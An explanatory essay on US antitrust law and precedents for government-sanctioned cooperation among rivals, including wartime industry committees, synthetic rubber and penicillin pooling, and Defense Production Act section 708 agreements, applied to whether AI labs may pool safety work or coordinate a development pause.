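# Government-sanctioned cooperation among competing firms: US precedents and what they allow AI companies to do

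## What does US competition law forbid rivals to agree on?

In 2026, leading AI companies said they wanted to cooperate on the safety of their models and the pace of development. They also said that US antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, might stop them.

Pooled safety work and a coordinated pause carry very different legal risks. Pooled safety work means testing AI models jointly, or sharing incident reports, research or computing, to make the models safe. A coordinated pause is an agreement among frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, to stop or slow specified development under stated conditions. Anthropic, one of those labs, wrote in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) judged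 a pause to be the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

The US government has let rivals work together before. Competing firms sat on industry committees in wartime. They signed government-approved agreements under the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Since 1984 they have run joint research ventures under a statute written for that purpose. Each arrangement was a response to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade.

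### No agreement, no breach

Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* of 1890 makes illegal any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between states or with foreign countries. All three take at least two parties, so a firm that acts alone cannot breach section 1, however much its decision affects the market. (Section 2 does cover single firms, but for monopolising a market or trying to.) A lab that shelves a dangerous model on its own judgement therefore does not breach section 1, but two labs that promise each other to shelve theirs have made an agreement, which a plaintiff must prove in every section 1 case.

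The agreement does not have to be a formal contract. In the two Supreme Court cases most relevant here, the Court found an agreement in a professional society's code of ethics and in a college sports association's television plan. Signing abroad would give firms little protection, because the Act counts foreign corporations as "persons" and covers dealings in foreign commerce that have a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce inside the United States.

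### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Read literally, section 1 would outlaw most commerce, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Judges have therefore long read it to bar only unreasonable restraints, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) again called "undue" in *NCAA v. Alston*. Judges use two methods to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, some agreements among rivals are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. For example, the only two bakers in a town might agree on the price of a loaf. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the bakers cannot defend it by showing that the price was fair or that one of them would otherwise have closed.

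Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, by which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the rule's purpose in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) with an English case from 1711. A baker had sold his business and promised the buyer not to compete with him for a limited time in the area it had served. The English court upheld the promise, even though it removed a competitor, because few people would pay for a bakery whose old owner could reopen next door. The restraint was ancillary, meaning that it served a larger, legitimate deal, and in the long run it made businesses easier to sell and so more worth building.

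Despite its name, the rule of reason lets courts consider only arguments about an agreement's effect on competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The line between this test and the per se rule is less sharp than the labels suggest. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts sometimes take a "quick look", a shortened review for arrangements whose harm would be plain to anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics.

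### Why output restrictions usually fail

An output restriction is an agreement among rivals to make, develop or release less than each would alone. Rivals who jointly make less can charge more, so courts put such agreements in the same class as price fixing. The leading statement is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla* (1984), a case about football.

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), with some 850 colleges and other voting members, controlled how college football was televised. Its plan for the 1982 to 1985 seasons capped the total number of televised games and limited each team to six appearances in two years. The NCAA had enforced similar plans since 1951, when the University of Pennsylvania announced that it would televise all its home games anyway. The NCAA declared it a member in bad standing, four scheduled opponents refused to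 play it, and Pennsylvania gave in. Thirty years later, a group of the big football colleges negotiated a contract with NBC that allowed more appearances. The NCAA threatened to discipline any college that took part, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

The trial judge found that many more games would have been televised without the plan, and that the networks paid such large fees because the NCAA kept games scarce. The Supreme Court agreed that judges ordinarily condemn such price fixing and output limits under the per se rule, because they are so likely to harm competition. But it did not apply the rule here, because in this industry some restraints are "essential if the product is to be available at all". Teams cannot sell a match, for example, until they have agreed on the size of the field and the number of players.

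The NCAA still lost, by seven votes to two. Under the rule of reason, it had to justify the cap on broadcasts itself, and it could not. It argued that the cap protected ticket sales, but the plan allowed television throughout the hours when colleges played. It also argued that the cap kept teams evenly matched, but the plan did not limit what a college spent on football. The justices did not require proof of market power before condemning a naked limit on output, meaning one that serves no larger joint project. Good motives and non-profit status did not excuse the cap.

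Frontier labs already build and sell models without any agreement to pause, so on a plain reading the exception does not cover a coordinated pause, because the pause is not what makes the product possible. A lab could argue for a broader reading. The Court accepted that college football, with unpaid players who must attend class, was a distinct product, and that a college that kept to those standards alone might soon be unable to compete. A lab could make the same argument about safe AI, but it would be asking a court to extend a doctrine built on sports leagues. The NCAA's own defeat suggests that even then the judges would examine each restriction separately. Pooled safety work mostly avoids this difficulty, because labs that share test results but still decide for themselves what to release and when have not limited output.

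### The engineers who pleaded public safety

Labs that agreed to pause would presumably say they did so to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of defence in *Professional Engineers*, and its ruling is the largest obstacle to a privately agreed pause.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed structures such as bridges and factories. In 1964 it adopted a code of ethics that forbade them to bid against one another on price. Clients were to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the two sides could not agree, the client could start again with another engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on comparing prices first had to withdraw. The society did not set fees, and nobody accused it of trying to.

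The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society admitted the essential facts and defended the ban as a safety measure. It argued that careful design is expensive, while a wasteful design is quick and cheap to draw up. Engineers under pressure to bid low would therefore skimp on design work, clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill, and the public would have to use the resulting structures. The trial judge ruled against the society without deciding whether any of this was true. The Supreme Court had to decide whether the judge should have examined the safety argument.

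The U.S. Supreme Court held that there was no need. It observed that the ban could protect quality only by keeping fees up, so the society's defence confirmed the harm to competition that the government alleged. The justices also thought that Congress, by passing the Sherman Act, had already judged that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, and that safety is among the qualities that improve when customers can choose. The Court conceded that there may be exceptions but held that judges may not look for them. It called the defence that competition is itself too dangerous "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the statute.

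The justices worried that such a defence would have no clear limit, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made. In their view, an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the Act, and an industry that believes competition is wrong for it should make that argument to Congress. Congress had by then exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and some newspapers, among others, from part of the Act.

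The order barred the society from adopting any policy or opinion that even implied competitive bidding was unethical, and the Court rejected the society's complaint that this violated free speech. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) records that the society then removed the ban on competitive bidding from its code, and that the justices reaffirmed the ruling in *Alston*. It treats the decision as an application of the per se rule, but the opinion is harder to classify because much of it explains what the rule of reason permits. The classification hardly matters for an AI lab, because the Court refused the safety defence even under the rule of reason, the more generous of the two tests.

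### What the ruling left open

The justices rejected the argument that firms may agree not to compete because competition is dangerous. They did not hold that safety is irrelevant, or that rivals may never cooperate for its sake. An individual client may still put quality above price, and an individual engineer may still decline to quote a price until the job is clear. Congress had told federal agencies to hire engineers without price bidding, and the Court saw no conflict with its ruling, since one buyer's choice does not entitle sellers to impose it on every other buyer.

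Courts also uphold rules that help a market work. The Court accepted that ethical norms may "regulate and promote" competition, and it left the society free to ask the trial judge to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A footnote mentions product-safety restraints that courts had upheld because they did not harm competition and were ancillary to protecting the public. That footnote gives AI labs only limited support, because the case it cites concerned a manufacturer and a wholesaler of its goods, not two rivals.

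Pooled safety work fits this space fairly well, because labs can agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or warn one another about a security flaw, without having to argue that competition is bad. A court would apply the rule of reason and ask whether the arrangement harmed competition in some other way, for instance by showing each lab its rivals' prices or launch dates. A coordinated pause fits badly, because it is meant to make members develop less, or later, than they would if they were competing.

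Two further openings are narrower. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left undecided whether courts could ever count benefits other than more competition in favor of a profession's rule. He still voted against the engineers, because their ban applied even when a client had given every candidate full details of the project. The government also conceded that the order did not stop the society from trying to influence government action, so rivals may jointly ask lawmakers for a rule that they may not impose on their market themselves.

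### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the federal antitrust laws, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A breach of section 1 is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The Justice Department uses these powers against cartels, meaning rivals who secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. It can also ask a court to stop an agreement without charging anyone. The FTC brings civil cases and has its own statute against "unfair methods of competition". Collins (2022), in course materials for Georgetown law students, notes that this provision falls outside the legal definition of "antitrust law", so private plaintiffs cannot use it to claim damages.

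State attorneys general also enforce antitrust law. According to the FTC, they can bring federal suits on behalf of their residents, sue for the state's own losses as a purchaser, or enforce state antitrust law. Felstead stresses that federal decisions about whom to pursue do not bind them.

Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. They filed 844 cases in federal district courts in 2014, and the annual total ranged from under 500 to over 1,300 in the previous decade. According to the FTC's *The Antitrust Laws*, anyone harmed by a violation can seek a court order against it and treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. The Department of Justice adds that plaintiffs can recover court costs and attorneys' fees, and that their suits often follow a criminal case. Liability is joint and several, so each member of an unlawful agreement is liable for the harm that all of them caused.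 If five labs caused a proven loss of $1 billion, the judgment would be $3 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from the richest lab.

The threat can deter firms from projects that a court would eventually have approved. A lab's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation as well as the chance of losing, and an assurance from one enforcer doesn't stop the others from suing.

### Forms of protection

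Congress and the agencies can lower that risk by different amounts. An antitrust exemption is a statute that takes specified conduct outside the antitrust laws. An antitrust defence is weaker, since a firm must plead and prove it after being sued or charged. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) recounts that the president could at first immunise firms for what they did at his request under a DPA agreement. In 1975 Congress replaced that power with a defence, open only to firms that can show, among other things, that they followed the statute and the terms of their agreement. For joint research, Congress has left firms open to suit but guaranteed that courts will judge them under the rule of reason, and limited what they pay if they lose. A law that orders the conduct outright lowers the risk most. Felstead calls this the cleanest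 solution for a pause, and the least likely in the near term.

| Protection, strongest first | What it gives firms that cooperate |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law orders the conduct, so a plaintiff has no private agreement to attack. |
| Antitrust exemption | The antitrust laws do not apply to the conduct that the statute specifies. |
| Antitrust defence | Plaintiffs can sue, but firms win if they prove that they met the statute's conditions. |
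| Guaranteed rule of reason with single damages | A court must weigh the benefits to competition, and a firm that loses pays the proven loss once. |
| Agency guidance | Federal agencies explain how they expect to enforce the law, while states and private plaintiffs remain free to sue. |

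## How did wartime industry committees work, and what protected their members?

In both world wars the US government asked competing firms to plan production together. In the First World War, these firms relied mostly on officials' goodwill for protection. In the Second World War, the Justice Department first promised in writing not to prosecute participating firms. From June 1942, a statute barred federal antitrust suits over conduct that the head of war production had certified as necessary.

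### The First World War

The Council of National Defense, a group of cabinet members, created the War Industries Board in July 1917 to direct materials and factories toward war work. The financier Bernard Baruch became chairman in March 1918, and under him the board had more than fifty commodity sections, each responsible for one type of goods, such as steel or leather. Many section chiefs came from the trades they supervised. Some took a token dollar a year from the government while their old employers kept paying them.

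Businessmen had been advising the government on purchases from their own industries since the spring of 1917, and critics complained that they represented both buyer and seller. That August Congress restricted government agents' role in contracts in which they had a financial stake. The government then dissolved the early committees, and industries chose their own "war service committees" to deal with the commodity sections. Buyers and sellers now had separate representatives, though both groups still came from the same circle of managers.

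The aircraft patent pool of 1917 was narrower. Two companies, Wright-Martin and Curtiss, held the main patents, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits and high royalties. At the government's urging, the industry formed an association whose members licensed their aircraft patents to one another. A member paid $200 for each aircraft it built, and most of the money went to the two main patent holders. The Attorney General advised in 1917 that the pool was lawful. The Justice Department later alleged that the pool weakened its members' incentive to compete in research, and in 1975 it obtained a court decree dissolving the pool.

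### Advising and deciding

In early 1941 the United States was rearming but not yet at war. The Office of Production Management (OPM), which coordinated defense output, wanted manufacturers to meet and work on shortages together. They hesitated because Thurman Arnold, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was energetically prosecuting cartels. *Time* reported that year that many manufacturers trying to follow OPM's lead feared Arnold would pursue them. The Supreme Court had also ruled in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal encouragement from officials did not excuse price fixing.

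On April 29, 1941, Attorney General Robert Jackson sent identical letters to OPM and the agency that controlled prices, setting out what firms could safely do. Fowler Hamilton's *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency* (1942) reproduces the letters' main terms. Hamilton headed the Antitrust Division's defense section, so he was describing a system he helped run.

Jackson said a committee could collect and analyse information and make recommendations to the government, but could not set policy for the industry or press any firm to comply with an official request. Officials alone decided whether an industry needed a committee and how to choose its members, though Jackson suggested that members represent the whole industry.

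Suppose OPM wanted makers of kitchen goods to use less tin. Their committee could report how much tin each product needed and recommend savings. OPM would clear the general plan with the Justice Department. Then OPM, not the committee, would write to each firm asking for a specific reduction, and OPM's general counsel would have to approve each request. If the manufacturers had agreed on the same cuts among themselves, Jackson's letter would not have protected them.

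President Roosevelt abolished the Office of Production Management on January 24, 1942, and gave its powers to the chairman of the new War Production Board, according to the office's published minutes. The board kept Jackson's rules. According to Hamilton, the board called every committee meeting under these rules, its representative presided, and it kept complete minutes. Members could meet without an official only to prepare information or advice that the board had requested, and they had to keep to that subject.

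In return, Jackson promised not to prosecute firms for what they did in good faith within the government's instructions. He kept the right to ask a court to stop any practice that proved contrary to the public interest, if the firms continued it after a warning. His promise bound only the Justice Department, so customers and competitors could still sue for treble damages.

Officials used the procedure to pool technical resources and to restrict output. Aircraft manufacturers licensed patents to one another, and small factories combined their machines to bid for defense contracts. Jackson's successor, Francis Biddle, allowed the factories to discuss such bids if OPM asked them to in writing, they sent any resulting plan to the Justice Department, and they did only what the approved plan covered. Makers of household washing machines converted to war production this way, and small manufacturers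 formed local pools in Toledo, St. Louis and elsewhere.

The Justice Department cleared plans for rival firms to build fewer cars, make less of certain types of sheet steel and use less chlorine in paper production. An official had asked for each cut, usually to free scarce materials for weapons, so factories switched to other products rather than simply making less. A coordinated pause in AI development would involve no such switch unless the labs moved the freed computing power to safety research. As shortages grew, the agencies relied less on requests and more on formal orders under their statutory powers. Hamilton thought it obvious that a firm obeying such an order faced no antitrust problem.

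### Section 12 certificates

The U.S. Congress (1942) wrote stronger protection into section 12 of the Small Business Mobilization Act, which became law on June 11. After consulting the Attorney General, the chairman of the War Production Board could certify in writing that an act or failure to act was "requisite to the prosecution of the war". If firms were complying with his written request or approval, nobody could then begin a prosecution or civil action over that conduct under the federal antitrust laws or the Federal Trade Commission Act.

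This was closer to an exemption than a defence, because it prevented suits from being brought. The ban on civil actions was not limited to government suits, so its wording also covered the private suits that Jackson's letter had left open. The ban did not mention state antitrust law. The Attorney General could advise against a certificate but had no veto.

Congress required the Attorney General to publish every certificate in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and to report to Congress at least every 120 days. It also let the chairman withdraw a certificate at any time, but firms kept their protection for what they had already done.

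Section 12 applied to omissions as well as acts, so an equivalent law today could cover a coordinated pause in training AI models as easily as pooled safety work, provided that an official found the pause necessary for the purpose the law named. In 1942 that purpose was winning a declared war. Section 12 was due to lapse six months after the war ended, or sooner if Congress or the president chose. According to the US Code's *Small Business Mobilization Act* (2012), Congress repealed it on July 25, 1947. Three years later Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which included a new scheme for voluntary agreements.

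### Postponed prosecutions

Firms already facing antitrust cases could also have them deferred. On March 20, 1942, the Attorney General, Arnold and the secretaries of War and the Navy agreed to review every federal antitrust investigation and suit. If either secretary stated in writing that a case would seriously interfere with the war effort, the Attorney General would defer it, though he could appeal to the president. The government would announce each decision.

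A postponement did not clear the firm. The Attorney General would resume the case once doing so would no longer threaten war production, and the four officials promised to ask Congress to extend the statute of limitations. They also refused to delay any prosecution for defrauding the government. Roosevelt approved the plan but warned that nobody should use "the nation's extremities as an excuse to violate any statute".

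Hamilton saw no conflict between prosecuting cartels and mobilizing industry. His colleagues had found private agreements that limited the supply of aluminum, magnesium, synthetic rubber, optical instruments and other military goods, and a lawsuit was one way to break them.

### Synthetic rubber

Before the war, the United States imported almost all its rubber from Southeast Asia. Synthetic rubber made up less than 1 percent of American consumption in 1941, according to American Affairs. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for a Senate subcommittee, traced the patents behind it. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired rights to the leading German process through deals with the chemical cartel I. G. Farben. Under those deals, Standard kept mainly to oil and Farben to chemicals.

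On December 19, 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard and the four big tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and U.S. Rubber) agreed to share technical information and patents through the Rubber Reserve Company, a government corporation. *Time* gave much of the credit to "nudges from the Department of Justice". In March 1942 Standard settled an antitrust case over synthetic rubber. Further agreements followed for each stage of production. The main product was GR-S, a general-purpose rubber made from butadiene and styrene.

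| What the firms shared | Participants | Terms, as Solo describes them |
|---|---|---|
| GR-S rubber | Standard, the four tyre makers and, later, other plant operators | Free licences in exchange for free licences, and a committee to exchange technical information |
| Butadiene | Oil and chemical companies | Government royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound, which the companies divided, and an adviser who passed on information |
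| Styrene | Oil and chemical companies | A similar capped royalty and the same adviser |
| Mixing rubber for tyres | The four tyre makers | Free licences and a technical committee |
| Butyl, a different rubber | Standard, as patent owner | Free licences during the war, then royalties of 5 percent of sales, falling to 3 percent |

The government paid for and owned the plants, and companies operated them in return for their costs plus a fee for each pound produced. Eleven university research groups also took part. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives the yearly output of GR-S as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945.

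The growth was enormous, but it came late. Rubber Reserve had promised 400,000 tons of GR-S for 1943, and an expert committee under Baruch had called for 450,000. Solo, who counted all types of synthetic rubber, found that the plants made little more than a third of what Baruch's committee wanted that year. He thought the Allies avoided serious consequences only by luck, because they put off the invasion of France until 1944.

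The plants fell short because they lacked equipment and workers and competed with producers of aviation fuel for petroleum ingredients. Solo did not blame the pooling of patents. Alcohol was a much more dependable raw material than petroleum, and it supplied more than four-fifths of the butadiene in 1943. Solo judged that nearly all the spending on petroleum-based butadiene plants was wasted in wartime terms. Conversable Economist's *when rubber was the critical imported good* (2026) points out that Standard and other big oil companies had favored petroleum. The firms that knew the technology best also had a stake in which version the government chose. AI labs that advised officials on a common safety test would be in the same position.

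The economic historian Alexander Field, whose work Conversable Economist summarizes, complains that most writers have "uncritically lionized" the synthetic rubber programme. Manufacturers still had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, and for some products they could not use synthetic rubber at all.

### Did the pool invent anything?

Solo's sharpest criticism was that the programme expanded production by known methods and invented little. He traced this to how the government paid companies. A company that made butadiene by its own process kept its royalty, but if it switched to a rival's better process, it might have to hand over part of that royalty. It gained nothing from the lower costs either, because the government covered its costs. A company that developed a better process under the agreements could expect no extra profit from it.

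Information exchange also worked unevenly. It went well enough among a few large firms that sat on a committee together, but a newcomer had to know that a particular piece of data existed, ask for it and justify the request to a technical adviser. The adviser handled all such requests alone and mediated patent disputes, while also working part time as director of a research institute in Pittsburgh.

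Solo was most critical of the years after 1945, when the government still owned the plants and paid for research. It had spent about $41 million on that research by 1952, yet the two most important advances of the period came from companies that had no government research contract at the time. Phillips Petroleum developed "cold rubber", a tougher product made at lower temperatures, and General Tire developed a cheaper rubber extended with oil.

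Goodrich could have developed both cold rubber and oil-extended rubber. It held nine patents on cold rubber before the war and put them into the patent pool. Its researchers told Solo that they had not pursued the idea after the war because their government contract left them no way to profit from it. The chemist behind oil-extended rubber began the work at Goodrich, but its managers were not interested, so he took the idea to General Tire.

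The historian Peter Morris reached a similar conclusion in his book on the research programme. He argued that the effort ultimately failed and that such government programmes are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

Defenders of the programme apply a different standard. PSLC reports the view that getting these companies to cooperate on a vital material during a war was a success in itself. A plaque in Akron, Ohio, whose text appears in HMDB's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program 1939-1945*, commemorates their "unique spirit of technical cooperation". The wartime research also solved practical problems. Chemists learned to stop the reaction at 72 percent completion, before the rubber became too hard to process, found out why some batches were slow to start reacting, and worked out how to measure the styrene content of the finished rubber. These advances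 helped the plants run, although none was a new kind of rubber.

That answers the criticism for the war years, when the country needed large amounts of rubber, but it is a much weaker answer for the decade afterwards. Even so, Solo's evidence counts more against the payment terms than against sharing itself. In 1955, within months of the plants' sale to private owners, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced a synthetic version of natural rubber. All three had been in the government programme, so they did not lack talent. Solo inferred that they had done this work privately, hoping to own the patents.

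For AI labs, the wartime record on rubber supports pooling methods that already work, such as tests for dangerous abilities or fixes for known security flaws. It gives less reason to expect a pool to produce new safety techniques unless the labs that contribute them benefit.

### Penicillin

By 1941, scientists at Oxford had shown that penicillin could cure infections, but they could make only tiny amounts. They brought the mould to the United States that summer. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould yielded far more penicillin when grown in corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch making.

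In late 1941 a federal medical research committee met with four drug companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, about penicillin. Each firm would do its own research and report the results to the committee, which needed that firm's consent to share them more widely. Merck and Squibb agreed to share more fully with each other in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them in September. The War Production Board took charge of expanding production in 1943 and selected about twenty companies for the work. American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

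The terms for penicillin were looser than those for rubber, since each firm could withhold what it learned. Much of the shared knowledge came from the Peoria laboratory, which was not competing with anyone and also found better strains of the mould. In a result that resembles Solo's account of rubber, companies and universities in the United States and Britain worked together to make penicillin chemically, without the mould, but found no practical method during the war. The chemistry was very hard, however, and rival teams might have done no better.

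### What depended on the war

The government was in effect the only buyer of synthetic rubber during the war. It owned the plants, set the fees and decided who received the product, so the companies had little chance to use their meetings to raise prices. AI labs sell to millions of customers, none of whom would attend the labs' meetings. If labs pooled their safety work, an official could keep prices and launch dates off the agenda, much as the War Production Board's chairmen kept committees to their subject. A coordinated pause would be harder to police this way, because the meeting would be about the timing of new models.

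Because Washington paid for the wartime plants and research, it could require companies to license their patents as a condition of taking part. It could also compensate them for work that no private customer would have ordered. AI labs could pay for shared safety testing themselves, since it costs far less than building a rubber industry. A pause would cost them revenue, and the wartime schemes offer little guidance on who should bear that loss, because car makers that stopped building cars got military orders instead.

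Wartime cooperation could last longer than its terms suggested. Section 12 and most of the rubber agreements were set to expire with the war or the national emergency, which gave firms and courts a fairly clear end point. Congress ended the GR-S exchange in 1946, but the styrene agreement ran until 1948 and those for butadiene and butyl until 1952. The Rubber Reserve Company resisted ending the agreements because it depended on the companies' research. The companies wanted to end them, and Solo suspected that they hoped to build up private know-how before the government sold the plants. An AI pause would have no comparable event to end it, so its members would need to agree at the start on what evidence would let them resume and who would judge it.

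## How does a Defense Production Act voluntary agreement work?

The scheme Congress created in 1950 is still in force, in a much stricter form. Under section 708 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4558), a federal agency can invite competing firms to draft a voluntary agreement. If the agency and the Attorney General both approve it, the firms gain a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out. No firm has to join, whereas Title I of the act lets the president compel companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work.

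The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) contains the rules the Energy Department issued in August 2025 for agreements with American nuclear energy companies. The rules describe how officials would carry out each step.

### The threat to national defense

The president must first identify circumstances that "may pose a direct threat" to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it. This is a fairly low bar because the threat need not be certain. President Trump used this wording in a June 11, 2026 memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

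The act's definition of "national defense" extends well beyond the armed forces. The definition, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), covers military and energy production, as well as "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the main federal disaster-relief statute and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, both of which Congress added after 1950.

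The definition does not mention public health, but the government relied on it during the COVID-19 pandemic. It does not mention AI either. An agency that wanted an agreement among AI labs would have to connect the agreement to something the definition lists, such as protecting critical infrastructure, in this case from AI-assisted attacks.

Until 2009, agreements had to help defend the country through preparedness programs and by expanding "productive capacity and supply" beyond essential civilian needs. Congress replaced that wording with a broader purpose, "national defense". The change matters more for a coordinated pause than for pooled safety work, because an agreement to develop less would have been hard to reconcile with a purpose of expanding supply. The Energy Department's rules still contain a version of the old wording, so an agency that copied them for AI would make a pause hard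 to justify again.

### Who can sponsor an agreement

A federal agency, called the sponsor agency, convenes, approves and supervises a voluntary agreement. The president can delegate this work only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. Before consulting any company, the official must get the Attorney General's approval and must have consulted the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days earlier.

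The defence applies only to agreements that the government initiated, so AI labs would have to wait for the government to invite them. If they negotiated a pact among themselves and then took it to the White House, the defence would not cover their earlier talks.

A sponsor also needs published rules for developing and carrying out agreements. The official proposes the rules for public comment, and the Attorney General must approve them after consulting the FTC chairman. The comment period lasts at least 30 days, and the final rules must appear in the Federal Register at least 30 days before they take effect, so an agency without existing rules would ordinarily need two months or more to put them in place.

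The Energy Department's rules apply only to nuclear energy companies, so AI labs could not use them. The rules of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters, look more adaptable. The Congressional Research Service says they require participants to open their records to both FEMA and the government sponsor, so the sponsor can evidently be a different agency.

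Officials can move faster if an event "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure" and the president personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary. The sponsor can then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government can publish the rule and the meeting notice as soon as practicable. A forecast that a future AI model might do such damage would probably not qualify, because the wording refers to an event and its results.

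### Drafting the agreement

Under the nuclear rules, the Energy Secretary or a delegated official first sends the Attorney General a written proposal. The proposal states the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the finding of a threat, the proposed participants and any coordination with other agencies. If the Attorney General approves it after consulting the FTC chairman, the Energy Department calls the companies together.

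The secretary or a delegate chairs each meeting, and the Attorney General and the FTC chairman must attend or send someone. The department announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Any interested person may attend and submit written views, so a participant's customers and smaller rivals can hear what it proposes. The department makes a verbatim transcript and sends it to the Attorney General and the FTC chairman.

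The secretary can close a meeting or withhold a record only on grounds that federal open-government laws recognize, such as classified information and trade secrets. AI labs working together on safety would depend on these exceptions, because they could not safely discuss in public how someone had tricked a model into helping build a weapon. A person who thinks the government has wrongly withheld a record can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where officials must justify withholding it.

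Companies may worry more about the transcripts than about who is in the room. The transcripts record everything a lab's negotiators say and go straight to the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. If the talks stray into prices or customers, those agencies will have a word-for-word account.

### Approval

Before an agreement takes effect, the official sponsoring it must certify in writing that it is necessary for national defense and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must also find in writing that its purpose could not reasonably be achieved without an agreement or by one "having less anticompetitive effects", and publish that finding in the Federal Register. Congress does not vote on the agreement, and the FTC chairman cannot block it.

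The Attorney General's finding is likely to be the harder one to obtain for an agreement that limits output. If labs proposed to share safety tests, the Attorney General could ask whether an independent body might collect the results instead, so that no lab saw its rivals' data. If they proposed a coordinated pause, the alternatives would include a shorter pause, a pause on fewer kinds of development, and letting each lab slow down on its own.

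Section 708 does not rule out any type of agreement in advance, including output restrictions. Unlike a court applying the per se rule, the Attorney General can consider the reasons for an output restriction and approve it if no less restrictive arrangement would work.

A voluntary agreement can be general, and its members then adopt a plan of action, which sets out the specific steps they will take. Since 1991 every plan has needed its own certification from the sponsor and its own finding from the Attorney General. So labs could not, for example, sign a broad agreement on "AI safety" and later decide among themselves that it covered a pause.

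### Working under the agreement

Participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it. A sponsor might struggle to defend an AI agreement that admitted only the two largest labs.

In the nuclear scheme, the Energy Secretary must call every meeting at which participants make decisions, or approve it in advance, and a federal employee must be present. The department sends the agenda to the Attorney General, the FTC chairman and Congress beforehand. It also announces the meeting in the Federal Register, but notice of a closed meeting may appear up to ten days afterwards.

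These requirements do not apply when a single company meets with the secretary only to deliver or exchange information, as long as the Attorney General and the FTC chairman promptly receive a copy. A similar rule for AI would let a lab report a safety incident to the sponsor without convening its competitors.

For five years, participants must keep all records of how they carry out the agreement, including their messages to one another and to any other company in the industry. They agree in writing to let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman inspect and copy these records. A company can mark the passages it wants kept from the public, with its reasons.

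The Attorney General and the FTC chairman monitor whether the agreement serves its purpose, whether the participants follow its terms, and whether it harms competition. The Attorney General reports to Congress and the president at least once a year on the effects of these agreements, and the sponsor reports on what each one has contributed to national defense.

An agreement lasts five years, and the sponsor and the Attorney General can extend it for another five by repeating their certification and finding. Before 2009 the term was two years. Either official can modify or end the agreement at any time after consulting the other and the FTC chairman.

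A company can leave an Energy Department agreement by giving written notice. If one lab left a shared testing scheme, the others could carry on without it. A coordinated pause is more fragile, because members may be willing to wait only while their strongest rivals are waiting too. Government approval would protect members from antitrust suits but would not oblige them to stay.

### What the defence covers

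Subsection (j) of section 708 gives participants a defence, not immunity from suit. A company can raise it in criminal cases, government civil cases, and private suits for treble damages. If the defence fails, the company can still win under ordinary antitrust law.

The company has the burden of proving that it took the action in question while developing an agreement or plan that the government had initiated, or while carrying out one that officials had approved. It must also prove that it complied with section 708, the agency's rules, and the agreement's terms. Any action taken to carry out an approved agreement or plan must be specified in it or fall within its scope.

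Even a company that does all this can lose its protection if the government neglects its own role. The defence is available only if the president or a delegate authorized and "actively supervised" the agreement. A lab that joined would therefore have good reason to insist that officials attend meetings and read the reports.

A plaintiff or prosecutor can defeat the defence by proving that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. The statute puts this burden on the plaintiff or prosecutor, although the Congressional Research Service lists the absence of such a purpose among the things a company must show.

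Here is how subsection (j) would probably apply to AI labs in some typical situations, assuming the government had initiated and actively supervised the agreement.

| What the labs do | Can they use the defence? |
|---|---|
| They discuss a shared safety test at an official drafting meeting, but nobody ever approves an agreement. | Yes, if they followed the rules. The text does not make protection for drafting depend on later approval. |
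| They run a test that an approved plan describes. | Yes, if they kept to the plan's terms. |
| They delay a model for as long as an approved plan specifies. | Probably, though the wording leaves some doubt. |
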